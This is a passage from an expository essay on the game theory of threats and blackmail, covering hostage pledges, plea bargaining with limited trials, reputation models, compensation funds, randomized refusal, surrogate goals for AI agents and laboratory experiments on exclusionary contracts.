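Changing the figures shows why the terrorists' motives matter. Suppose a group values publicity so much that it gains 20 from holding hostages even without a concession, and loses only 10 from a failed abduction. It then gains 5 on average from an attack even when it has no hope of a concession, so the government's reputation for firmness does not deter it. Protection can still deter the less fanatical group. If nine abductions in ten fail, that group loses by attacking even if it is certain that the government would give in.

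The government's lack of information also undermines its pledge not to give in. Suppose it loses 50 by giving in, and loses 20 by refusing for most hostages but 200 for a few very important ones. It will keep its pledge for most hostages but break it for the important few, so terrorists who can choose their hostages will take the important ones. Economists call such a pledge time-inconsistent because the government makes it sincerely but later has good reason to abandon it.

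Anything that increases the loss from breaking the pledge strengthens it. If one concession would lead to further abductions and another loss of 160, the government would lose 210 in all by giving in, so it would refuse even for the most important hostage. Lapan and Sandler studied reputational losses of this kind in a version with several periods. A constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty for officials who gave in would have a similar effect.

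### One trial and ten defendants

A prosecutor usually faces a different problem from the Baron's. He may be willing to take a defendant to trial, but have the staff and court time for only a few trials. The earlier estimate that a prosecutor could keep up his threats until about 99% of defendants refused assumed that the courts could handle the resulting trials.

In *The Prisoners' (Plea Bargain) Dilemma*, a 2010 summary of their longer 2009 paper, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar ask why defendants plead guilty when they know that the prosecutor can't try them all. They compare the defendants to a battalion of unarmed soldiers facing one opponent whose gun holds a single bullet. If they all charged, they would overwhelm him and lose at most one man. He stops them by threatening to shoot the first one who moves.

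Suppose a prosecutor has ten defendants and can hold one trial. Conviction is certain and carries 10 years, and he offers each defendant 8 years for a guilty plea. If all ten refuse, he tries one and has to drop the charges against the other nine. With an equal chance of being the unlucky one, each defendant faces

1/10 × 10 = 1 year

in expectation. Yet all ten can end up accepting 8.

The prosecutor manages this with a publicly known order of priority. The defendant at the top of the list knows that he will use his one trial on her if she refuses, so she pleads guilty and takes 8 years instead of 10. The trial is then still available for the second defendant, who can work this out and also pleads guilty, and so on down to the tenth. Without any trial being held, they serve 80 years between them instead of the 10 they would have served if all had refused.

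The threat works mainly because the prosecutor tries defendants in a set order. If he chose at random among those who refused, a defendant who expected everyone else to plead guilty would still plead guilty, since she would be the only candidate for trial. But if she expected even one other person to refuse, her expected sentence would be only 5 years, and she would refuse as well. All ten refusing would then be as stable as all ten pleading guilty. Without a list, he would need enough capacity for nine trials to rule this out, so a clear list is, as Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar put it, a substitute for resources.

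In practice, defendants can usually guess without a published list that murder comes before manslaughter, manslaughter before theft, and someone facing several charges before someone facing one. The prosecutor can also choose when to make each offer and to whom. According to the abstract of the original 2009 paper, such timing creates conflicts of interest among defendants who might otherwise have acted together.

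Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar don't think reputation alone can explain the guilty pleas. They agree that a prosecutor deals with defendants year after year and would like to seem tough. But people can't believe he will try everyone if they know he lacks the means. Kreps and Wilson's Baron could have punished all twenty targets if he had been willing to accept the losses, and his targets were unsure only about his willingness. The prosecutor can hold only one trial, however vindictive he is. Reputation may still matter for the defendant at the top of the list, who has to believe the prosecutor would hold that trial.

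The post *plea bargaining 201* (2009), on the legal blog Simple Justice, complains that the argument leaves out the defence lawyer. It says that plea bargaining isn't a staring contest between prosecutor and defendant, and that any competent lawyer knows how few cases can go to trial and should use this in negotiation. Lawyers ought to know this, but the defendants in the example already know it and plead guilty anyway. Telling the defendant at the top of the list that there is only one trial doesn't help her. Lawyers could make more difference to defendants lower on the list, who may be unsure of their place.

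The idea that one trial is enough also depends on the defendants being much alike. Baker and Mezzetti (2001), in *Prosecutorial resources, plea bargaining, and the decision to go to trial*, modelled a prosecutor who faces a single defendant and doesn't know whether she is guilty. Every innocent defendant rejects the plea offer, and so do some of the guilty. When the prosecutor has more resources, a larger share of the guilty accept. If some defendants will reject any offer because they are innocent, the prosecutor with one trial can't use a list to get every defendant to accept.

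### Why a no-plea pledge unravels

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar give several reasons to expect defendants to fail if they try to protect themselves by promising one another that they will all refuse plea bargains. Most defendants never meet, and the prosecutor can start bargaining with a suspect before charging her. No court would enforce a contract that penalised someone for pleading guilty. Even gangs have trouble holding their members to such a promise, because a member can often plead guilty without the others finding out.

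They then consider a stronger version, in which each defence lawyer offers her client a form that binds the client never to plead guilty. The prosecutor must then either try those who sign or drop the charges against them. If the form is completely binding and all ten defendants sign, nine go free, but the one at the top of the list goes to trial and gets 10 years. She can foresee this, so she doesn't sign and takes the 8 years instead. The second defendant is now first in line among those who might sign, so she also declines. The pledge unravels from the top, just as the refusals did.

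The promise therefore has to be binding, and people have to make it before they know their place on the list. Ten people who signed before learning who came first would each face an expected sentence of 1 year instead of 8. Defendants rarely have this chance, because they can roughly infer their place from the charge. Shopkeepers who expect a gang to move into their street may have a better chance, provided the gang hasn't already made its preferences obvious.

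A public defender's office could coordinate its clients by refusing all plea offers on their behalf. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar mention occasional strikes of this kind. But the lawyers would sacrifice the client at the top of the list for the others, which breaches their duty of loyalty to her. If the strikes worked well, the state could also assign the cases to many separate lawyers, who would find it harder to act together.

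Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar don't conclude that abolishing plea bargaining would help defendants. The prosecutor can hold only one trial partly because pleas allow the state to get by with so few. Without pleas, the state would probably pay for more trials or make them cheaper. The expected sentence of 1 year holds only if the state doesn't respond to defendants' refusals by expanding the courts.

### What a lone refusal changes

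In both kinds of model, someone who refuses alone can expect punishment, at least if she refuses early in the Baron's series. The models differ in how her punishment affects everyone else.

Suppose the fifth of the Baron's twenty targets resists, and punishing her costs him 5. He is certain to punish her, because he would lose all later payments if he spared her. But punishing her doesn't improve his reputation, because an ordinary Baron and a vindictive one would both have done it. The other targets still think there is a 0.5% chance that he is vindictive. The Baron is 15 worse off than if she had paid, and the next target pays as before.

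Armstrong's extorter hoped that somebody would resist so that he could make an example of her. This fits Milgrom and Roberts's model better, because the rivals in it also suspect that the chain may never fight. The first price war rules this out and makes later rivals more cautious. An extorter can therefore gain from a resister while people still doubt that he would punish anyone, but probably not once they are sure that he would punish an early refusal.

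A threatener with an endless series of targets can let some of them refuse without damaging his reputation. In some of the many equilibria that Milgrom and Roberts describe, the chain never fights in certain towns, such as every hundredth one. Rivals open freely in those towns and stay out of the rest. The exceptions don't hurt the chain's reputation because everyone knew about them beforehand. The Baron is in a similar position if he wants to spare known resisters, so he needs the payers to know the rule before he applies it.

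The threatener has less reason to spare anyone if he doesn't know what his targets are like. Kreps and Wilson briefly discuss a chain store that faces a series of rivals, each of whom plays once. The rivals are all of the same kind, but the store doesn't know which. Even a store that dislikes price wars will then quite often fight the first few entrants, just to keep the weaker kind "honest". In blackmail, this means punishing the first people who refuse, so that those who would otherwise pay don't imitate resisters. Kreps and Wilson add that a weak rival who plays only once has little motive to pretend to be strong, so she nearly always stays out.

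A person whom the Baron threatens again and again is in a better position, because she can build a reputation of her own. Kreps and Wilson model this as a war of attrition, in which each side keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give up first. Let *p* be the chance, in her opinion, that he is vindictive. In the version where demands follow one another almost continuously, the two sides are evenly matched if he puts the chance that she is a resister at

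*p* ^ (*b* / ((1 − *b*)*a*)).

With *p* at 0.5% and a punishment cost of 5, this is about 74%. A target would need a strong reputation as a resister to stand up to a Baron whom hardly anyone suspects of being vindictive. If each punishment costs him 100, the figure drops to about 0.3%, so a very slight suspicion that she is a resister is enough. In either case, an ordinary Baron will eventually give in to a real resister, though she suffers his punishments until then. Ghosh, Gratton and Shen (2013), in *Terrorism*, use a similar war of attrition to model the conflict that follows when talks between terrorists and a government fail, and find that it can be long and wasteful.

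When the number of trials is limited, a lone refusal can help other people much more. If the fourth of the ten defendants is a resister, the prosecutor uses his only trial on her. She gets 10 years, and the three above her on the list have already accepted 8 years each. The six below her can all refuse and go free if they know what has happened. A resister at the bottom of the list also gets 10 years but helps nobody.

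The list works less well if any of the defendants might be resisters. Suppose each of the ten has a 5% chance of being one, and all must answer at the same time. The sixth defendant thinks there is about a 77% chance that nobody above her will refuse. Her expected sentence if she refuses is about 7.7 years, less than the 8 she would get by pleading guilty, so she refuses. The seventh can then be sure that somebody above her will go to trial, so she and the three below her refuse without any risk. The prosecutor gets fewer than five guilty pleas on average.

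The prosecutor does better by approaching the defendants one at a time and letting each see that the trial is still available. Each defendant then pleads guilty until the prosecutor reaches one who resists, which gives him an average of about 7.6 pleas. His main worry is that somebody will use up his capacity to hold trials, whereas the Baron's is that people will think him too soft to punish. He might therefore keep a second trial in reserve, or drop the case against a known resister if he could do it without the others noticing.

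### Shared funds and compensation

Victims of ordinary extortion can share their losses, unlike defendants, who can't serve one another's sentences. With the same figures in money, a gang demands 80 from each of ten shopkeepers but can burn down only one shop, which would cost its owner 100. The shopkeeper at the top of the gang's list loses an extra 20 by refusing, but her refusal saves the other nine 80 each. If they each contribute 2.50, they can give her 22.50 after the fire, which leaves her better off than if she had paid the gang.

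The ten shopkeepers could also agree to split the whole loss, at 10 each. The gang could still collect sums below 10, because each shopkeeper would find paying cheaper than contributing to the repairs. Sharing the loss therefore lowers the most that the gang can demand from nearly 100 to about 10.

The fund may have trouble getting contributions. With only nine contributors, the organiser can make the fund conditional on everybody paying in. Someone who holds back would then lose 80 to save 2.50, so nobody has a reason to hold back. In a town with a thousand shops, nobody can expect everybody to pay in. If the fund can go ahead without any one shopkeeper, each will be tempted to leave it to the rest.

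Compensation is less effective against a threatener who relies on reputation, unless it covers nearly all of the loss. The earlier example had twenty targets, a demand of 10 and a punishment of 100, and the targets thought there was a 0.5% chance that the Baron was vindictive.

| Compensation for a punished refuser | Her cut-off | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | the last two |
| 50 | 20% | the last three |
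| 80 | 50% | the last seven |
| more than 90 | above 100% | everyone |

Compensating targets for half the damage leads only one more of them to refuse. With compensation above 90, a target loses less by refusing than by paying, even if she is certain to be punished, so the fund effectively makes her a resister. An ordinary Baron then gains nothing by punishing anyone. A vindictive Baron would punish all twenty and cause 2,000 of damage. But the chance that he is vindictive is only 0.5%, so the group loses 10 on average, compared with the 180 that the first eighteen would otherwise have paid him.

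This assumes that the fund can't run out of money. If it can, an ordinary Baron may punish people simply to empty it. When each punishment costs him 5, he could punish thirteen refusers for 65 and then collect 70 from the other seven. To deter him, the fund would need at least 1,260, enough to compensate fourteen people and more than six times what he is demanding from the whole group. If each punishment costs him 100, the fund needs only enough to compensate two people. A fund is therefore most practical against a threatener who finds punishing expensive or can do it only a few times.

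A fund that reimburses targets who pay has the opposite effect. If it returned half the Baron's demand, each target's cut-off would fall to 5%, and only the last of the twenty would refuse.

Targets can also pay for protection, but this may only divert the threat to someone else. Sandler and Arce describe countries that compete to spend more on security so that terrorists will attack elsewhere. Sharing intelligence about the terrorists without also agreeing on how much to spend can make this competition worse, because each country uses the information to divert attacks more effectively.

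Targets may also leave it to each other to remove the threatener. In one of Sandler and Arce's examples, action against a terrorist group costs a country 6 and gives it and its ally a benefit of 4 each. If both act, each gains 2, but a country that acts alone loses 2 while its ally gains 4, so neither acts. If the terrorists' favourite target would gain 8 from its own action instead of 4, it acts alone and the other benefits without acting. A group with one especially vulnerable member may therefore need less coordination than a group whose members are equally vulnerable.

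Bargaining rules can sometimes protect targets who can't organise to protect themselves. *Capped Plea Discounts and Prosecutorial Resources* (2017) analyses a limit on how much a guilty plea can reduce a sentence. It concludes that such a cap makes nobody better off when the prosecutor can try every defendant. When he can't, the cap may help innocent defendants, though it may also hurt guilty ones. The defendants don't have to trust one another or sign anything, but a legislature or a court has to impose the cap.

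## Policies other than flat refusal

A Countess who always refuses loses 100 whenever the Baron misjudges her or writes to her along with everyone else. She can reduce this loss by paying most of the time, but not quite often enough for him to profit. She can also try to give him something harmless to threaten her with.

### Refusing one time in ten

In Yudkowsky's model, the Baron profits from a threat only if the Countess gives in more than 10 times in 11 (about 91%). She can set this probability, for instance by rolling a ten-sided die and refusing only on a one. The averages below assume that he publishes whenever she refuses.

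| Chance that she pays | Baron's average gain per threat | Her average loss per threat |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 92% | 1.2 | 17.2 |
| 90% | −1 | 19 |
| 80% | −12 | 28 |
| 0% | −100 | 100 |

A Baron who knows that she pays 90% of the time has no reason to write to her. If he writes anyway, she loses 19 on average, instead of the 100 she would lose by always refusing.

The saving is greater when the demand is small compared with the damage. In mechanical blackmail, the demand is $1,000 and the damage is $1,000,000 to each side. If the target pays 99.9% of the time, each letter costs the blackmailer $1 on average and the target $1,999. The nine refusers who got letters by mistake lost $9 million in total. Under this policy, their expected total loss would have been about $18,000. Schwarz would also have less to object to, since the person holding the letter pays 999 times in 1,000.

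But the deterrent is now very weak. If the Baron thinks the Countess pays 92% of the time when she really pays 90%, he expects a profit and sends the letter. She can allow for such mistakes by paying only 80% of the time, but she then loses an average of 28 on each letter he still sends. She also has to refuse more often if he carries out only some of his threats, though she then loses less on average from each refusal.

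A Baron who resolves to threaten the Countess whatever she does loses 100 each time if she always refuses. If she pays 90% of the time, he loses an average of 1 per threat and she loses 19, so he can more easily wait for her to change her policy.

### Unfair offers and unknown payoffs

Yudkowsky described a rule of this kind for the ultimatum game. Suppose two people are dividing $10 and the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If the other player offers her $4 and keeps $6, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, which leaves him with slightly less than $5 on average. If he offers $1, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9. He therefore does best by offering $5. She still gets something from most unfair offers, whereas a responder who rejected everything below $5 would get nothing from them.

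The same method works in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. A crash costs each of them 100. If only one swerves, he loses 1 and the other gains 5, and if both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average of 2. Suppose one driver instead commits himself to going straight on. If the other swerves with probability *s*, he gets

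5*s* − 100(1 − *s*),

which is less than 2 when *s* is below about 97.1%. She therefore swerves 97% of the time. He averages 1.85, slightly less than the coin toss would have given him, and she loses about 4 on average instead of the 100 she would lose by never swerving.

The Countess doesn't need to know why the Baron committed himself. This is an advantage over the policy FAWS suggested, which required her to tell a naturally reckless Baron from one who had trained himself to be reckless. If she pays both 90% of the time, she loses 19 on average to the naturally reckless one instead of 10, but she can't make the mistake of always refusing him and losing 100.

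The Countess does need to know the payoffs. If she knows nothing about the Baron's payoffs, supporters of the rule advise her to refuse outright. If she knows a little, they advise her to pay rarely enough that she is certain the threat won't reward him. Suppose she knows only that he would lose somewhere between 20 and 100 by publishing. A Baron who would lose 20 breaks even when she pays two thirds of the time, so she should pay less often than that.

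This gives the Baron an odd reason to exaggerate how much publication would cost him. If it would cost him 20 but he convinces her that it would cost him 100, she pays 90% of the time and he makes an average of 7 per threat. With a target who doubts his resolve, he would want to understate the cost instead.

Refusing outright is also bad advice when the other side would gain by carrying out its threat. A bank that repossesses a house recovers some of its money, so a borrower who refuses on principle to pay her mortgage will lose the house. Here too, she can ask what the other side would do if it thought she did not respond to incentives. The answer distinguishes the bank from the Baron before she calculates any probabilities.

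### When a whole group refuses sometimes

The Baron stops making money from a group when one target in eleven refuses. His average is the same whether one eleventh of the group always refuses or everyone refuses one time in eleven. In a group of 1,000, he collects about 9,090 and loses about 9,090 either way.

If the blackmailer sends his letters anyway, how the refusals are distributed matters a great deal to the targets. When only 91 resisters refuse, each resister loses 100 and everyone else loses 10. When everyone refuses one time in eleven, each person loses about 18 on average. The total loss is almost the same, but in the second case everyone bears the same risk.

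People who share the risk also need less confidence that their policy will work. Suppose the participants all choose alike, everyone else pays, and the letters will certainly come if the participants pay too. Then each participant must refuse slightly more often than the second column of this table shows.

| Participants among 1,000 targets | How often each must refuse | Average loss if the letters come anyway | How sure they must be that the letters won't come |
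|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 99.9% | 99.9 | 90% |
| 200 | 45.5% | 50.9 | 80% |
| 500 | 18.2% | 26.4 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 18.2 | 45% |

The 91 people in the first row face nearly the same choice as ordinary resisters. If all 1,000 take part, they should adopt the policy even if they think it is slightly more likely to fail than succeed.

A person who adopts the policy alone gets no protection. If one of the 1,000 pays 90% of the time and the rest always pay, the Baron's average gain falls from 10,000 to 9,989. He still writes to her, and she loses 19 on average instead of 10. He also has less reason to spare her than to spare a resister, since he would save only 1 instead of 100. A single check that cost him 1 would use up that saving. It would take 910 people paying 90% of the time to make his threats unprofitable.

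The same is true of taxes on a larger scale, whether or not one regards them as a threat. A citizen who refused to pay in one year out of eleven would not persuade the government to stop taxing her. It would prosecute her, partly to deter other taxpayers from refusing.

Even a large group would find the policy hard to enforce. A target who has just rolled a one would rather pay 10 than lose 100, and nobody else saw the die. If she pays, she can claim that she rolled a six. A record of how she answered many threats would eventually expose her, but most people aren't blackmailed often enough to have one.

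### A harmless thing to threaten

The other policy leaves the target just as likely to pay but makes the punishment harmless. Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in 2016 while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that tries to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Tobias Baumann published the first account of it in 2017 and coined the term "surrogate goal".

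In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Bob might threaten to kill Alice unless she gives him money. Alice therefore makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses and he carries out this threat, the sphere exists but she is still alive. Such spheres hardly ever occur otherwise, so her new aversion doesn't interfere with the rest of her life.

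In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) try to build the idea into language models. In their example, a competitor threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob instructs his AI agent to mind the competitor burning $100 as much as it minds the advertisements. The competitor can then threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost her the same but do Bob no harm.

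Suppose the Countess comes to dread the Baron burning 100 of his own money as much as she dreads publication. In the following table, the Baron's payoff comes first, and the Countess's payoff includes only what she cared about before the change.

| | She pays | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| He threatens to publish | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |
| He threatens to burn 100 | 10, −10 | −100, 0 |

The Baron is no worse off, because she is as likely to pay as before and he loses the same amount if she refuses. If she pays 95% of the time, he makes 4.5 per threat either way, while her average loss falls from 14.5 to 9.5. She could give him a reason to switch by coming to dread a bonfire of 99 as much as publication. CLR calls the general requirement "concession equivalence": for any demand, the target is as likely to give in to the substitute threat as to an equally credible threat against what she originally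 cared about. The threatener can lose slightly less by carrying out the substitute, to compensate him for any doubt about whether it will work.

Flat refusal takes away the Baron's income, which may give him a reason to punish people who adopt it. A surrogate goal leaves his income intact, so Baumann hopes it would not provoke such punishment, but this also means that the demands and payments continue. The Countess still hands over 10 whenever she would have before, and the Baron can spend it on blackmailing someone else. Baumann accepts this and recommends combining surrogate goals with other measures. For instance, if the Countess also refuses one time in ten, the Baron still loses 1 on average by threatening her, but her average loss falls from 19 to 9.

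### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is a special case of the safe Pareto improvements that Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off. It is "safe" if people can be certain of this without estimating how the original game would have gone.

In one example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil, and each appoints a representative to decide whether to claim it. If both send armies, each country gets −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. The countries can agree to tell their representatives to make any claim by sending a political leader instead of an army, and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were worth −3 to each country, although it is really worth 1.

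The representatives now face a game with the same structure as before. If they play it the same way, every result is as good as it would have been, except that a harmless dispute replaces the war. Suppose they would have played the symmetric equilibrium, in which each sends the army a quarter of the time. War would then break out one time in sixteen, and the agreement would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know these figures to see that they should sign.

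The players also don't need to agree about what is fair. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that two drivers in a game of chicken may each expect the other to swerve, so neither will welcome a coin toss. A safe Pareto improvement depends only on the players treating the new game like the old one, whereas a policy of swerving 97% of the time depends on the coin toss being the right standard of fairness.

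That assumption can fail, because once the Countess knows that a refusal will lead only to a bonfire, anyone advising her on her original interests would tell her to refuse. If she does, the bonfire stops working as a threat and the Baron goes back to threatening her with the letters. He may also make larger demands if he expects failed threats to do less damage. CLR argues that people will agree to these arrangements only if agreeing doesn't encourage the other side to bargain harder. It may therefore matter that a target adopts her surrogate goal before she decides how firmly to resist, so that she still fears the bonfire when she decides.

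A surrogate goal improves on paying, but refusal may also be better for her than a surrogate goal. If a known policy of refusal would stop the Baron from writing, it would leave her with 0, while a surrogate goal leaves a payer with −10. Oesterheld himself has raised this gap in the case for safe Pareto improvements. A safe Pareto improvement can be better for everyone than the default and still be worse for one party than some third policy. The surrogate goal is most useful to a target whose refusals sometimes fail to deter blackmail.

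### Would the Baron believe it?

The Baron will threaten the Countess with the bonfire only if he believes that she fears it. If he thinks her new fear is a trick, he will threaten her with the letters instead, and she will be no worse off than if she had never changed. But once she has changed, she has an incentive to hide her fear of bonfires from anyone who might exploit it. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it.

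People usually learn what someone cares about by watching what she does. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, notes that this makes a good surrogate goal hard to demonstrate, because it should hardly ever affect her behaviour. People have seen the Countess guard her letters, but they haven't seen her do anything about bonfires. She could show that she cares by spending money to prevent them, but that would be wasteful. Baumann thinks the idea suits AI systems better than people, because designers might give a system a surrogate goal from the start and let others inspect it.

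The Baron may also know better than she does how much he would lose by publishing. Suppose he would lose either 80 or 100, and only he knows which. A bonfire of 99 attracts him only if he would lose 100. A bonfire of 79 attracts him in both cases, but makes threats more profitable. If she pays 90% of the time, a Baron who would lose 100 by publishing loses an average of 1 on each threat to publish, but gains an average of 1.1 on each threat to burn 79. Her attempt to make the threat harmless therefore gives him a reason to threaten her.

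### What the onlookers learn from a bonfire

Communal blackmail makes all this harder, because the Baron punishes resisters mainly to frighten other people. Suppose the Countess is the only resister among 1,000 targets, and the only one with a surrogate goal. This combination is likely, because targets who always pay are never punished and so gain nothing from making the punishment harmless. The Baron already knows that the Countess won't pay, whatever he threatens, so he cares about how the 999 payers will react when he responds to her refusal by burning his money instead of publishing her letters.

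The payers may be impressed, because he has shown that he will accept a heavy loss after a refusal, which an ordinary bluffer wouldn't do. But they are afraid that he will publish their letters, not of bonfires, and he hasn't published hers. A payer who hasn't heard of her surrogate goal may conclude that he doesn't publish when people refuse.

The Baron saves 1 by burning 99 instead of publishing, but he loses 110 for each payer who starts refusing as a result. He should therefore publish if he thinks the bonfire has more than about a 0.9% chance of leading one more payer to refuse. If the Countess settled for a bonfire of 50, he could accept a chance of up to about 45%. But burning 50 is weaker evidence that he would bear a loss of 100. If his other targets also settled for a bonfire of 50, he could keep threatening them until one in six refused, instead of one in eleven.

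The bonfire could be disastrous for a Baron of the kind that Kreps and Wilson described, whose targets pay because he might enjoy punishing people. A man who enjoyed publishing letters would have no interest in burning money. By accepting the substitute, he would prove that he was ordinary, and nobody would pay him again. *Factors of extortion scenarios* makes a related point about members of the mafia, who may gain respect and authority by carrying out their threats. They would gain much less by burning their own cash. Oesterheld and Conitzer's assumptions are also weakest here, because the two expect those assumptions to fail in many games where players can make further commitments or play repeatedly.

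A surrogate goal would work better if the whole group shared it. If all 1,000 targets dreaded bonfires, and knew this about one another, one bonfire would frighten the rest as effectively as publication does now. The Baron would collect the same payments and lose as much on each refusal, but the resisters would suffer no real harm. Baumann wonders whether the outrage human groups feel when an enemy burns a flag or a holy book already works something like this, though he doubts that anybody planned it.

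Groups would find it hard to arrange surrogate goals deliberately. If Alice's relatives also want her to live, a threat to kill her puts pressure on the entire family. If each of them has adopted a different surrogate goal, a threat to create a platinum sphere frightens only Alice, and Bob may prefer the death threat because it pressures more people. If they all adopt the same one, a threat meant for a single relative may cost the others money too. Baumann proposes matching surrogate goals to original goals so closely that each surrogate threat frightens exactly the people the original threat would have frightened. But he sees no obvious way for many separate agents to agree on the matching, and some of them might do better by choosing a rarer surrogate goal that fewer blackmailers would think of threatening.

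## Laboratory tests of threats and refusal

In Kreps and Wilson's model, an ordinary Baron collects from most of his twenty targets because each thinks there is a small chance that he is vindictive. The model assumes that the targets reason backward from the last target and revise their suspicions exactly as probability theory requires. Economists have tested whether people behave this way by having volunteers, usually students, play similar games for money.

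### Do people protect a reputation?

*Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) reports experiments with a lending game of eight rounds. In each round, a lender decides whether to lend, and a borrower who gets the loan decides whether to repay it. Most borrowers earn more in that round by keeping the money, but the experimenters gave a few of them payoffs that made repaying the better choice. An ordinary borrower has a reason to repay in the early rounds, so that lenders think he is one of these few. An ordinary Baron has the same kind of reason to punish early refusals.

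After playing the eight-round game many times, people behaved roughly as the theory predicted, except that borrowers repaid more often and kept repaying for longer than it predicted. Camerer and Weigelt calculated that this would make sense if lenders believed that 17% of borrowers preferred to repay, in addition to those to whom the experimenters had given that preference.

If all twenty targets thought there was a 17% chance that the Baron was vindictive, even the last would pay, because the Countess's cut-off is 10%. But people may find it easier to believe that a stranger is honest than vindictive. A later test of the lending game produced similar results with the original payoffs, but when the experimenters changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour didn't shift in the direction the theory predicted.

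The lending game also differs from blackmail in that a borrower shows whether he repays every time somebody lends to him, while a Baron whose threats work never has to show whether he would carry them out.

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, tested the chain-store game. One monopolist faced a series of different rivals over eight periods. "Weak" monopolists earned more in any single period by letting a rival in, while "strong" ones always earned more by fighting. Many weak monopolists fought every rival who entered in the early periods. This corresponds to a Baron punishing early refusals even though each punishment costs him money.

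Weak monopolists fought entrants even when the experimenters had created no strong monopolists. If everyone had known this and reasoned back from the last period, as Selten described, nobody would have fought. The weak monopolists may have expected that their rivals would still suspect them of liking to fight, or they may not have reasoned this way. The results in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* also contradict several of Kreps and Wilson's predictions, so they are stronger evidence that people punish early than that the model correctly explains why.

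Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) object that the experiment simplified the players' choices so much that its results may not apply to real markets. They also describe a 2000 classroom experiment by Capra and colleagues in which established firms only sometimes achieved a monopoly. In their view, economists still have no experimental design that reliably produces predatory pricing.

Repeated dealings don't always produce a reputation. *Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust* (Landeo, 2015) reviews an experiment by Martin, Normann and Snyder in which a manufacturer could have profited from a reputation for limiting supply. Manufacturers who dealt with the same retailers for ten rounds did not get significantly different results from those who met new retailers each round.

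A blackmailer also needs targets who give way. Edlin, Roux and colleagues (2019), in *Hunting Unicorns*, studied one monopolist and one potential rival, and found that the threat of price cuts discouraged the rival from entering. But the monopolist could carry out his threat without selling at a loss, whereas the Baron loses 100 by publishing. The monopolist also had no other rivals to frighten.

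### Dividing two buyers

Experiments on competition law come closer to the problem of a divided group. In these experiments, a monopolist has two customers, and a more efficient competitor can enter the market only if both are free to buy from it. The monopolist offers to pay each customer for a promise to buy only from him. If either signs, the competitor stays out and both customers pay monopoly prices.

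Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011), in *Naked exclusion in the lab*, had 198 students in Copenhagen play versions of this game for twenty rounds. If both buyers refused, each got 500 points and the seller got 50. If either signed, each buyer got 165, plus the seller's payment if she had signed, and the seller kept 500 minus what he had paid.

The buyers do best if both refuse, but a buyer who refuses alone does worse than one who signs. The ten defendants facing a prosecutor who could hold only one trial had a similar problem. The seller's offer isn't blackmail in the strict sense, because the seller doesn't threaten to hurt anyone who refuses.

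When the seller had to offer both buyers the same amount, he offered 194 on average. At that offer, a buyer who signs gets 359 for certain. Refusing gets her 500 if the other buyer also refuses and 165 otherwise, so she should refuse only if she is more than 58% sure that the other will. About 65% of buyers refused, which made refusing slightly better on average. But the seller needed only one signature, and he got at least one 53% of the time.

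Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, varied whether the seller could make different offers to the two buyers and whether the buyers could talk before answering. When the seller had to make equal offers, letting the buyers talk made them more likely to keep the market open, and the seller made more generous offers.

Free, nonbinding statements like the buyers' may help targets coordinate with one another, even if they are useless for persuading the blackmailer. A buyer who intends to refuse wants the other to believe her and refuse too, and with the Copenhagen payoffs, a buyer who intends to sign gains nothing by hiding it. A payer, however, has a reason to pretend to the blackmailer that she is a resister.

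The seller could undo some of the effect of the buyers' talking if he was allowed to make them different offers. Landeo and Spier found that he then often tried to divide the buyers by offering one much more than the other, and that being able to make different offers made him more likely to succeed. When the buyers couldn't talk, this ability made no clear difference. In the 2008 version of the paper, Landeo and Spier also reported that the seller did worse when he made his offers in secret.

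Buyers were also more likely to sign when a human seller chose the offers than when a computer made similar ones. Landeo suggests that people may want to return the favour when a person makes them an offer that seems fair. This result may not apply to blackmail, since victims are less likely to feel grateful for a blackmailer's demand.

### Approaching buyers one at a time

In the Copenhagen experiment, the order of the offers mattered more than whether they were equal.

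| How the seller made his offers | How often he succeeded | Average total he paid when he succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once, equal amounts | 53% | 286 |
| Both at once, different amounts allowed | 59% | 254 |
| One after the other, with the first offer public | 81% | 248 |
| One after the other, with the first offer secret | 74% | 261 |

The difference between 53% and 59% is not statistically significant. Sellers who made simultaneous offers also earned less on average when they tried to buy one signature outright (119 points) than when they made two moderate offers (208 points). Approaching the buyers in turn helped sellers, which supports the idea that a prosecutor with one trial does better by bargaining with defendants one by one.

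In theory, the first buyer should sign for a single point. If she refuses, the seller can offer the second buyer 336, which is more than the 335 she would gain from competition, and still profit. But first buyers almost never accepted offers of 35 or less, and sellers offered them more than 180 on average.

Boone and colleagues compare this to the ultimatum game, where people also turn down low offers. But refusing a low offer here was also often the more profitable choice. When the first offer was public and the first buyer refused it, the second buyer signed only 51% of the time. Refusing therefore brought the first buyer an average of

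0.49 × 500 + 0.51 × 165 ≈ 329 points,

which is better than signing for anything less than about 164. The theory assumed that the seller would always buy the second signature if he lost the first. In practice, he offered more than 335 only 64% of the time, and the second buyer refused a quarter of those offers.

These last refusals look irrational for someone who cares only about her own points, but refusing could mean giving up very little. If the second buyer had signed for 336, she would have gained one point and the first buyer would have lost 335. Some students may have refused out of kindness to the other buyer or to spite the seller.

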